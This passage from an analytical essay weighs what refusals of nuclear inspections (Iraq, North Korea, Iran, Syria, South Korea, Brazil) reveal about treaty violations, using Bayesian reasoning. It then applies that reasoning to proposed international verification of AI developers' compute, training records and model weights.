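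Syria gave excuses for its refusals that a compliant state might also have given if one of its military buildings had just been bombed. The excuses were false, but proving this took 19 years and a change of government. Throughout that time, Syria had tons of undeclared uranium that the bombs had missed.

### Iran's undeclared sites, 2002 to 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to produce heavy water, which some reactors need. The IAEA has since conducted two long investigations, the first from 2002 to 2015 and the second from 2019 onwards (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*).

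Early in the first investigation, inspectors asked to take swabs at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran put them off until August 2003 and renovated the building in the meantime. The delay drew attention to the building, and the swabs still picked up enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material.

Delay worked better for Iran at the Parchin military base. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a bomb in a building there, and asked to see it in early 2012. Iran refused, and satellite photographs then showed it demolishing structures and moving earth at the site. In 2015 Iran let its own staff take samples under the agency's supervision. The samples contained two man-made uranium particles, too few to establish whether the tests had taken place. That December the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated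 effort related to bomb design until the end of 2003, and said it had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

The second investigation drew on documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Iran kept inspectors out of two places for several months in 2020, and the inspectors found traces of uranium when they got in. IAEA (2025), a board resolution from November 2025, lists five earlier resolutions, from June 2020 to November 2024, that urged Iran to clear up the open questions. The board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025. DW reports that three members voted against the finding, 11 abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 in favour.

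According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency's May 2025 report, on which the board relied, gave clear evidence of past violations at four locations but no evidence of a current secret programme. The work at those locations dated mainly from the early 2000s or before. The evidence therefore did not support treating Iran's refusals in 2020 as a sign that it was secretly building a bomb. Iran was hiding what it had done almost two decades earlier, much as Iraq had worried about admitting old lies.

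The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, argued that the absence of evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that the programme was peaceful. The board's finding was narrower. If a state has kept inspectors away from material, their failure to prove diversion is only weak evidence that none occurred.

### Iran since June 2025

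In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, citing threats of attack and the confidentiality of its information. The IAEA still could not verify Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. That uranium would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

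Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day of the board's finding. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the bombers targeted. The declaration is mildly reassuring, because a state that wanted a secret plant had no obvious reason to announce one. But Iran has since had almost a year and a half to use or empty the plant without anyone checking.

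The four Western governments insist on Iran's legal duty and emphasise that the agency has lost track of a stockpile it used to verify, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The American ambassador to the IAEA said the vote was necessary to show that safeguards "are not optional".

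Just before that vote, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, made the opposing case in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026). He said that safe access is "materially impossible" while attacks continue, and that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. He relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on obligations that have become impossible to perform and the other on fundamental changes of circumstances. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material in more than two decades of inspections.

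The danger is real. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the board's vote. Withdrawing inspectors from a war zone was sensible, but that does not explain why Iran kept them out once they were willing to return. The legal argument is also too broad. The article on impossibility applies when something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, which might excuse Iran from showing a collapsed centrifuge hall but not an intact laboratory.

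Iran's explanations have also been inconsistent. Najafi told the board that Iran had neither stopped nor suspended its obligations. But Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a law its parliament had passed, partly because the agency had not condemned the attacks. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran formally ended the agreement that November in response to a critical board resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

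President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to submit to verification, but only as part of a diplomatic deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This suggests Iran sees access partly as something to trade. A compliant state under sanctions would have as much reason to trade access as a violator would.

Iran's handling of its uranium is even harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether uranium was hidden to protect it from bombing or to keep it from inspectors. As the strikes began in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. It said it would explain them later, citing national security as the reason for the delay. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* points out that Iran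 still had obligations under its safeguards agreement.

Syria also refused inspectors after an air strike and turned out to be guilty, but inspectors knew less about its site beforehand than they did about Iran's. Syria had never declared the building that Israel bombed, whereas inspectors had visited Iran's main enrichment plants for years and had verified almost all of its 60% uranium shortly before the attack. Iran's refusal has therefore prevented the agency from checking whether a known stockpile is still in peaceful use, and the earlier cases give little guidance on that.

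### South Korea's experiments

South Korea's case shows that a concealed violation can be minor. In 2002 and 2003 the IAEA asked to see laser facilities at a state research institute in Daejeon. The government declined because it had not yet brought the Additional Protocol into force and believed it had no duty to agree.

The protocol took effect in February 2004, and in August South Korea disclosed that scientists at the institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of around 10% and a peak of 77%. Inspectors also learned of an undeclared experiment in the early 1980s that had separated less than a gram of plutonium. The government blamed the scientists and said it had not authorised the enrichment.

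In November 2004 the IAEA expressed serious concern but found no sign that the experiments had continued. South Korea had used undeclared nuclear material, but the board did not declare it non-compliant or report it to the Security Council. Critics complained that the board would have treated a less friendly state more harshly. Whether or not they were right, the case shows why board findings are a poor measure of violation.

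The case also shows that a state can legally decline a voluntary inspection while having something to hide. The protocol that later made such refusals illegal also helped reveal what the state had hidden.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende to make fuel for its power reactors. Brazil let IAEA inspectors into the plant but hid the centrifuges behind panels. Brazilian officials said that the navy had developed an unusually efficient design and that inspectors might leak it to competitors.

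The accusers had reasons for suspicion. Brazil's armed forces had run a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s, and Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol. If inspectors could not see the machines, they might not notice that someone had rearranged the pipes to produce more highly enriched uranium. Some outside experts suspected that Brazil was hiding parts or designs it had obtained abroad.

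After a visit in October, the two sides agreed on a solution. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but exposed more of the pipes and valves around them, so inspectors could track the uranium going in and out. The agency considered this sufficient and has not reported any diversion at Resende since.

Brazil accepted filtered access of the kind described earlier, which supports its explanation. A state that planned to divert uranium would have had more reason to object to measurements of the flow than to inspectors seeing the machines. The compromise did not settle whether the design was Brazil's own. The case counts as a refusal without a known violation, and outsiders can usually establish no more than that about a state that has kept something hidden.

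### Violators that let inspectors in

Inspectors visited Libya's declared research reactor at Tajura while the country secretly bought centrifuges, uranium and drawings for a bomb, so Libya does not belong in a list of refusals. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up the programme in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. In the Nonproliferation Review (2009), Jonathan Tucker describes how American, British and international experts then verified Libya's disarmament.

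Romania's new government similarly asked the IAEA in 1992 to investigate a small plutonium experiment that its communist predecessor had carried out in 1985. Like Iraq before 1991, these states had no need to refuse inspections, because inspectors looked only at what the states had declared.

### A cautious tally

The table lists Iraq's two periods on separate lines and Iran's disputes by investigation. "None found" means later inspections or searches found nothing that meets the definition.

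| Dispute | Undeclared nuclear activity or banned weapons | Hidden weapon, or work towards one, at the time | When outsiders learned the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Yes | Yes | 1991 to 1995 |
| Iraq, 1996 to 1998 | None found | None found | 2004 |
| North Korea, 1992 to 1993 | Yes | Yes | 1992 (samples) and 2006 (bomb test) |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998 to 1999 | None found at the site | None found at the site | 1999 |
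| Iran, first investigation | Yes | Yes, in 2003 | 2003 to 2015 |
| South Korea, 2002 to 2003 | Yes, on a tiny scale | None found | 2004 |
| Brazil, 2004 | None found | None found | From late 2004 |
| Syria, from 2008 | Yes | Unclear | 2026 |
| Iran, 2019 to June 2025 | Yes | None found | By May 2025 |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Not yet |

Six of the nine resolved disputes involved a violation under the broad definition, or seven if North Korea's cheating elsewhere makes Kumchang-ri count as one. Under the strict definition, only three clearly did, or four if Assad's government still wanted a bomb after losing the reactor.

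Counting by country gives a different result, since every one of the six states in the table except Brazil has a violation against it. But this count ignores timing. It scores the accuser as right about Iraq's obstruction in 1998 because of what Iraq had done in 1991. It also gives a country with many disputes the same weight as a country with one.

Nine disputes are too few for a reliable percentage, and they are not independent. Iraq, North Korea and Iran account for six of them, and each kept the same system of government throughout. The total also depends on how the disputes are divided. Counting Parchin separately, for example, would add another unresolved case.

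Obstructing inspections doesn't prove that a state has a current hidden weapons programme. Iraq in the late 1990s and Brazil both obstructed inspections without having one. Kumchang-ri shows that a refusal also doesn't prove that the violation is at the refused site.

### Who gets onto the list

Inspectors demand unusual access mostly from states they already suspect. They asked to see North Korea's waste sites because their samples had contradicted its declaration, and they sought access in Syria because Israel had bombed a building there that looked like a reactor. A list of states that refused will therefore include many violators, even if guilty states are no more likely to refuse than innocent ones.

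To illustrate how large this effect can be with invented numbers, suppose there are 10 violators and 190 compliant states. If violators refuse intrusive inspections 60% of the time and compliant states refuse them 10% of the time, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 6.

| Whom the accuser asks | Violators that refuse | Compliant states that refuse | Violators' share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
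| All 200 states | 6 | 19 | 24% |
| 8 violators and 12 compliant states | 4.8 on average | 1.2 on average | 80% |

The states behave identically in both rows. The share of violators among those that refuse more than triples only because the accuser chose states that were more likely to be violators.

Researchers' choice of cases adds a second selection effect. Koch and colleagues examined four arms control disputes, including Iraq and North Korea, all of which involved violations. They acknowledge that the sample could be called skewed, but reply that agreements nobody ever violated "are rare indeed". Their choice makes sense for studying how to respond to cheating, but it excludes refusals by states that never cheated.

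Refusals by compliant states also tend to end without publicity. Brazil's dispute is well known because it concerned a whole enrichment plant and reached the newspapers. If a state turns an inspector away because of a safety drill and lets them in the next morning, hardly anyone outside the IAEA will hear of it. The agency's confidentiality rules keep many such details private.

The table also undercounts violators. A state that refused inspection and was never exposed would be listed as unresolved or, worse, as a case where nobody found anything, making refusals look more innocent than they are. A violator that let inspectors in and fooled them would not appear at all, so violators would seem more likely to refuse than they are.

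The timing is also biased, because guilt tends to be proven sooner than innocence. One swab can prove that a state had undeclared uranium, but proving that it had none may require searching the whole country. Outsiders became confident that Iraq had no stockpiles only after an army had occupied it. An innocent state that refuses inspections and is never invaded may remain under suspicion indefinitely, and historians will keep counting its case as unresolved.

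### Why the tally is not a likelihood ratio

Six violations among nine resolved refusals give odds of 2 to 1. It is tempting to conclude that a refusal doubles the odds of a violation, but this confuses the odds after a refusal with the amount by which the refusal changed them. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of violation after refusal}}{\text{odds of violation before refusal}} = \frac{2}{\text{prior odds}}$$

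The tally gives at best a numerator, and only for states that accusers had already decided to challenge. How much a refusal reveals therefore depends on how many of those states were violators to begin with.

| Violators among the challenged states, before any refusal | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 67% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.5 |

What these nine cases show about refusal depends on how often accusers challenge actual violators. If few of the states they challenge are violators, refusal is strong evidence of guilt. If two-thirds are violators, refusal adds no evidence either way. If the share is higher still, refusal would be a sign of innocence, perhaps because violators prefer to admit inspectors to places they have already cleaned.

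Estimating the ratio directly would require two figures missing from the table: the share of violators that refused comparable requests and the share of compliant states that did. The first calculation should include Libya and Romania. The second should include the many states that opened a building when inspectors asked and received no news coverage. The requests would have to be similar because opening a university laboratory in peacetime is much easier than opening a military base during a war.

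## AI developers and states that withhold verification data

Nobody can count AI refusals as they can nuclear ones, because no international agreement in force in December 2026 gives inspectors a right to examine AI data centres or training records. The closest diplomatic steps have been much smaller. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

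Domestic rules go further. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes audits by oversight bodies in the European Union, the United States and China, and requirements that developers report on their own systems. It warns that these self-reports cannot replace outside checks. But a company that refuses one of these audits is refusing its own regulator rather than a rival state.

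### What an agreement would ask for

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. States would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

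The table lists what inspectors would want under such a treaty. The last column draws partly on Daley's account of what monitoring could reveal.

| Request | What it would help to establish | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory, with locations and serial numbers | Whether chips have gone missing | Where to aim an attack, and how quickly a state could expand its computing |
| Cluster layout | Whether the chips could train a large model | Bottlenecks, and how a leading company organises training |
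| Training logs, power and network readings | Whether a run stayed within the limit | The pace of experiments and how often equipment fails |
| Training code and data | Whether the developer used only approved methods | Trade secrets and personal information |
| Weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | What the model can do | The model itself, if someone copies them |
| Staff interviews | Whether anyone is doing banned research | Unpublished ideas, and whom to recruit |

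The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices from a training site. But it would require the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything the body received, unfiltered. An American company would have to assume that the Chinese government would see its declarations, and a French company would have to assume that both governments would see its own.

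Leaked weights do much more harm than a leaked chip inventory. Stolen weights give a rival a finished model at once, while an inventory goes out of date as the company replaces its chips. A compliant developer therefore has a much better reason to withhold its weights than its chip count, so an accuser should treat withholding the count as stronger evidence of a violation.

### Leaders and followers

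The developer with the best excuse for refusing to disclose may also have the strongest motive to cheat. A leading developer has the most valuable code and weights to protect, but it also has the chips and staff to carry out a forbidden training run and may expect to gain the most from one. Daley adds that if a large lead brings a lasting advantage, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rivals, while a follower might welcome it.

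In this example with invented numbers, every violator refuses to disclose, 80% of compliant leaders refuse and 10% of compliant followers do.

| | 100 leaders | 100 followers |
|---|---|---|
| Violators, all of which refuse | 30 | 10 |
| Compliant parties that refuse | 56 of 70 | 9 of 90 |
| Likelihood ratio of a refusal | 1.25 | 10 |
| Probability of violation before a refusal | 30% | 10% |
| Probability of violation after a refusal | 35% | 53% |

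Before any refusal, a leader is three times as likely as a follower to be a violator, but a refusal barely changes that estimate because most compliant leaders refuse too. A follower has less to protect, so its refusal is stronger evidence of a violation. If the accuser did not know which developers were ahead, a refusal would mainly help it identify the leaders, since they account for 86 of the 105 refusals.

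An accuser may still have good reason to act on the leader's refusal. Suppose that missing a leader's violation would do three times as much harm as a false accusation, because the leader's secret run would go furthest. For a follower, suppose the two harms are equal. By O'Neill's rule, the accuser should act against a leader once the probability of violation passes 25%, and against a follower once it passes 50%. After a refusal, the probability is above the threshold in both cases.

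Some American critics of arms control expect followers to be more likely to cheat than leaders. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China wants limits on AI because it is behind in several critical areas and intends to break those limits. On this view, American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. The paper supports this by comparison with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War, which is weak evidence about a treaty that hasn't been written. But the example doesn't depend on leaders being more likely to violate a treaty. If the two priors are swapped, a leader's refusal implies only a 12% chance of violation and a follower's implies 81%.

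The example depends much more on the assumption that few compliant followers refuse. A follower may want to hide how far behind it is, as Britain hid its shortage of arms between the wars. Companies that have told investors they are close to the frontier have an obvious reason to hide a lag. If more than about 21% of compliant followers refused, a follower's refusal would be weaker evidence of a violation than a leader's, and if half of them refused, it would imply only an 18% chance of violation. An accuser therefore needs to know which parties have something to protect, including a weakness.

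### When a state answers for a company

Companies own most of the chips and records, but a treaty binds states. The MIRI draft requires the state where a suspected site is located to grant access to it. A company willing to admit inspectors may therefore appear to refuse when its government has blocked access, perhaps because the same cluster also runs work for an intelligence agency.

Suppose that 20 of 100 companies are violators and all of them refuse inspection, while 24 of the 80 compliant companies also refuse. A company that refuses then has a 45% chance of being a violator. Now suppose that governments also block half of the inspections that the other 56 compliant companies would have accepted, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. That adds 28 refusals from compliant companies, and the probability falls to 28%.

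A government may also fail to approve a request because no office has the authority to do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other state bodies with a stake in AI policy, but reports that Beijing lacks a body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems. A request that involves several of these bodies could go unanswered for months even if no one had decided to hide anything.

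Conversely, a company with something to hide can persuade its government that an inspection would threaten national security. South Korea's government said it had never authorised the laser enrichment that its refusal had helped to hide.

Designers of verification systems often ignore the difference between companies and states. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies conspire. That assumption is sensible for engineers who want a system that is hard to cheat, but poor for interpreting a refusal, because it rules out every explanation in which the company and the government want different things.

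An accuser can sometimes tell the two apart by asking for something that only the company could have reason to withhold, such as records from a cluster that does no government work. Employees are another source of information, and a government can close a building to inspectors more easily than it can silence everyone who has worked there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, ranging from features built into chips to methods that rely on staff. The MIRI draft would void any contract that stopped employees from reporting violations, and would have states offer them asylum.

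### Companies that do not know what their records show

A large developer may not know whether its records would clear it. The MIRI draft counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for better training settings as training runs, so a company would have to add up work by several teams, some of which may have deleted their logs. As in Dye's model of managers who may lack information, the accuser cannot tell a company that lacks the evidence from one that is hiding it.

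Even complete records can produce a false alarm. One proposed check is to rerun a piece of computing work and compare the result with what the company declared. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or a mistake by the checking software. If a compliant company's work produced a mismatch once in every 1,000 pieces on average, inspectors who checked 1,000 pieces would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If a single mismatch counted as a violation, that company would have good reason to refuse the check.

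The same sample would also have a 63% chance of catching a violator that had disguised one in every 1,000 pieces of work. Checking 5,000 pieces would raise both figures to 99%, so more sampling doesn't help the accuser tell honest errors from a violation. The parties need to measure the honest error rate in joint tests before they decide how to interpret a failed check.

A company can also choose ignorance by not keeping logs. Not having logs is a weaker excuse once a treaty requires tamper-evident records from a fixed date, since a gap after that date is itself a breach. It remains a reasonable excuse for earlier work.

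### Ways to prove compliance without showing everything

Developers would have fewer honest reasons to refuse if a check revealed only whether they had complied. In one method, called attestation, a chip uses a built-in key to sign a record of what it has been running. Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers who share machines. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the gap between these products and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips is substantial but narrowing. MIRI, in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, also doubts that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

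Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate, expected fully satisfactory chip mechanisms to take two to five years from 2025 and less secure ones to take only months. Cankaya would rather stop looking for a complex chip that two rival states both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering trace impurities in the silicon. This sabotage is nearly impossible to detect because it leaves the chip's layout unchanged.

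Cankaya's alternative checks samples of a data centre's work. Simple devices on its network cables compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. Only the hashes leave the site. The accuser later picks some of them at random, and the company must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers in its own building, where each side has supplied machines it trusts. The computers confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the work and check it against the rules. They release a verdict only if their results match.

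Either side's computer can still leak a little information if it is programmed to return a wrong answer. The missing verdict then conveys one bit, the equivalent of a single yes or no, so Cankaya proposes limiting how many such faults the parties tolerate. The system exists only as a design, although its parts are mostly ordinary equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the hashing step. Neither the system nor this hashing method can cover a cluster that nobody has declared or found.

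Measurements that reveal less about a company also reveal less about violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines what an accuser could learn from electricity use. Power readings alone place only a weak limit on hidden computing, because an operator can choose the number format and data for its hidden work, and a power meter cannot detect that choice. Rerunning the declared work on the accuser's own machines would narrow the uncertainty, but some would remain because energy use varies with the chip, its software and its cooling.

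Zero-knowledge proofs, which Glaser and colleagues adapted for warheads, should leak the least information. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes existing systems that can prove that a particular model produced an answer, or that a developer carried out each training step on data and weights it had fixed in advance. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it can leave most of a large model unchanged. Full training is far harder to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to training's length, its use of randomness and its complexity, which is orders of magnitude greater than that of producing an answer. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan for when they mature.

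Zero-knowledge proofs also have limits that faster computers will not remove. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), the proof reveals nothing about the secret system, but the public claim being proved might. If only one possible design could satisfy a rule, proving that a system satisfies it reveals the design. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend on outside judgement, such as a laboratory test of a drug that an AI system designed. These claims are harder to check quickly and privately. Whether a model is dangerous probably also depends on outside judgement.

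*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes another approach, a public record of training that anyone can check with little computation. The record is meant to leak very little, but the method assumes a trusted verifier who knows the full starting state of the training run. Rival states would first have to agree on who that verifier would be.

They might instead agree on a place to run the checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the researcher Yonadav Shavit's proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust, for checks that zero-knowledge proofs cannot yet handle efficiently. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, similarly proposes a data centre that both sides have verified. Such a centre is still only a proposal, and a company would have to trust it with data that Cankaya's design keeps in-house.

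*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) gives the clearest figure for leakage. It describes an AI auditor that works inside a protected part of a processor and answers a limited number of questions about private files, and it proves that a hostile questioner could extract at most about 80 bits per session. That is roughly ten characters of text, far too little to steal a model. But two sessions could reveal a 128-bit encryption key if the files contained one, and 80 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could tell a rival a good deal about how a leading company trains its models. One version of the system also has to show some of the data to the company that supplies the AI auditor.

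Better methods would make refusals more informative. If one of them cut the share of compliant leaders that refuse from 80% to 39%, a leader's refusal would be as strong a sign of violation as a follower's in the original example. If it cut the share to 10%, a refusal would imply an 81% chance of violation. In 2026 no accuser can assume refusal rates this low, because a compliant company can reasonably distrust equipment that nobody has tested against a hostile state. The work is still at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, which is building verification tools, is still asking companies and governments which claims it should make provable first.

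### When better analysis makes the same data more revealing

Daley warns that better software also extracts more secrets, so he argues that technical progress can make agreement harder. Even a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip purchases, the reports might show when the next model is due.

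A party that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves the accuser less certain that the party is complying. The accuser then asks for more data or improves its software, and either response gives the party more to fear and more reason to withhold data. Domestic opponents of the treaty can cite the remaining uncertainty to demand still more access.

The loop also changes how strongly a refusal suggests a violation. Suppose that 30% of leaders are violators and that all of them withhold their power and network logs. Suppose also that only 20% of compliant leaders withhold theirs, since the logs reveal little. A leader that withholds its logs then has a 68% chance of being a violator. If new software can extract more from the same logs, and 60% of compliant leaders withhold them as a result, that chance falls to 42%. An accuser that kept using the old figure would overestimate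 the chance of violation because of its own technical progress.

Daley's conclusion does not always follow. If software doubled what an accuser could learn about both violations and secrets, the accuser might be able to ask for half as much data and learn as much about each as before. Agreement becomes harder only if software makes secrets easier to extract by more than it makes violations easier to detect, or if the accuser keeps asking for as much data as before. The argument is strongest for data the accuser already holds, because a company that handed over its logs in 2026 cannot take them back when better software arrives in 2029.

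Daley's remedy is filterability, his term for designing each channel so that the inspected party can verify what the accuser collected, kept and passed on. He mentions research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that anyone could do this for AI computing against a hostile state. Cankaya's design goes some way towards filterability by keeping the plain data in the company's building, where both sides can examine old records with newer software. The accuser can then benefit from later progress without holding the records itself.

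### What should follow a refused inspection

Most proposals focus more on detecting violations than on what happens when a party refuses to be checked. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other experts, discusses how to turn the aims of AI policy into concrete claims that inspectors can check. It compares three ways of checking them: oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring. Its stated purpose is to support dialogue, and its abstract names no penalty for refusing an inspection.

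AMC Insights (2026), a proposal from Uppsala University, addresses an earlier obstacle. States seldom demand a challenge inspection (one at a site they suspect) if a great power backs the suspect. Under the proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger these inspections automatically. The suspect could still refuse, but its refusal would be easier to interpret, because a demand that follows a fixed rule is less likely to be a pretext.

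Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. For Cankaya, a company that cannot produce data matching its own hashes has failed the challenge outright. If it produces the data but the rerun gives a different result, or if the two sides' computers produce conflicting results, an investigation follows. Cankaya leaves the content of that investigation to politicians, but insists that it must end by attributing the failure to either a technical fault or malice.

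The MIRI draft is more specific about some refusals than others. If a state withholds training code or data, the technical body can deny permission for the training run. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Neither rule depends on inferring guilt, because both stop the suspicious activity whether the party is hiding a violation or a trade secret. A compliant party can decide whether its secrets are worth the lost computing time.

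The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, would both have to approve a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host state would then have 24 hours to grant access. Either power could therefore vote down an inspection of its own territory and never have to refuse access, though other states would probably read the vote as a refusal. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, which might include an order to switch off its own chips. Large training runs, by contrast, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side could prevent a run from starting by withholding approval.

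No article in the draft sets a penalty for refusing a challenge inspection that the council has approved. The refusal would breach the duty to grant access, and other states could take it to the dispute procedure. The accused state would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres.

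A state can take protective action before the council reviews it, provided the state has "credible evidence" that another state is working towards superintelligence or about to start. The draft treats force as a last resort, but does not specify whether a refusal to disclose counts as credible evidence. In the example, a leader that refuses still has a 65% chance of being in compliance. Scher and colleagues cite the December 1998 air strikes on Iraq as a precedent for protective action, although Iraq by then had no known stockpiles of banned weapons.
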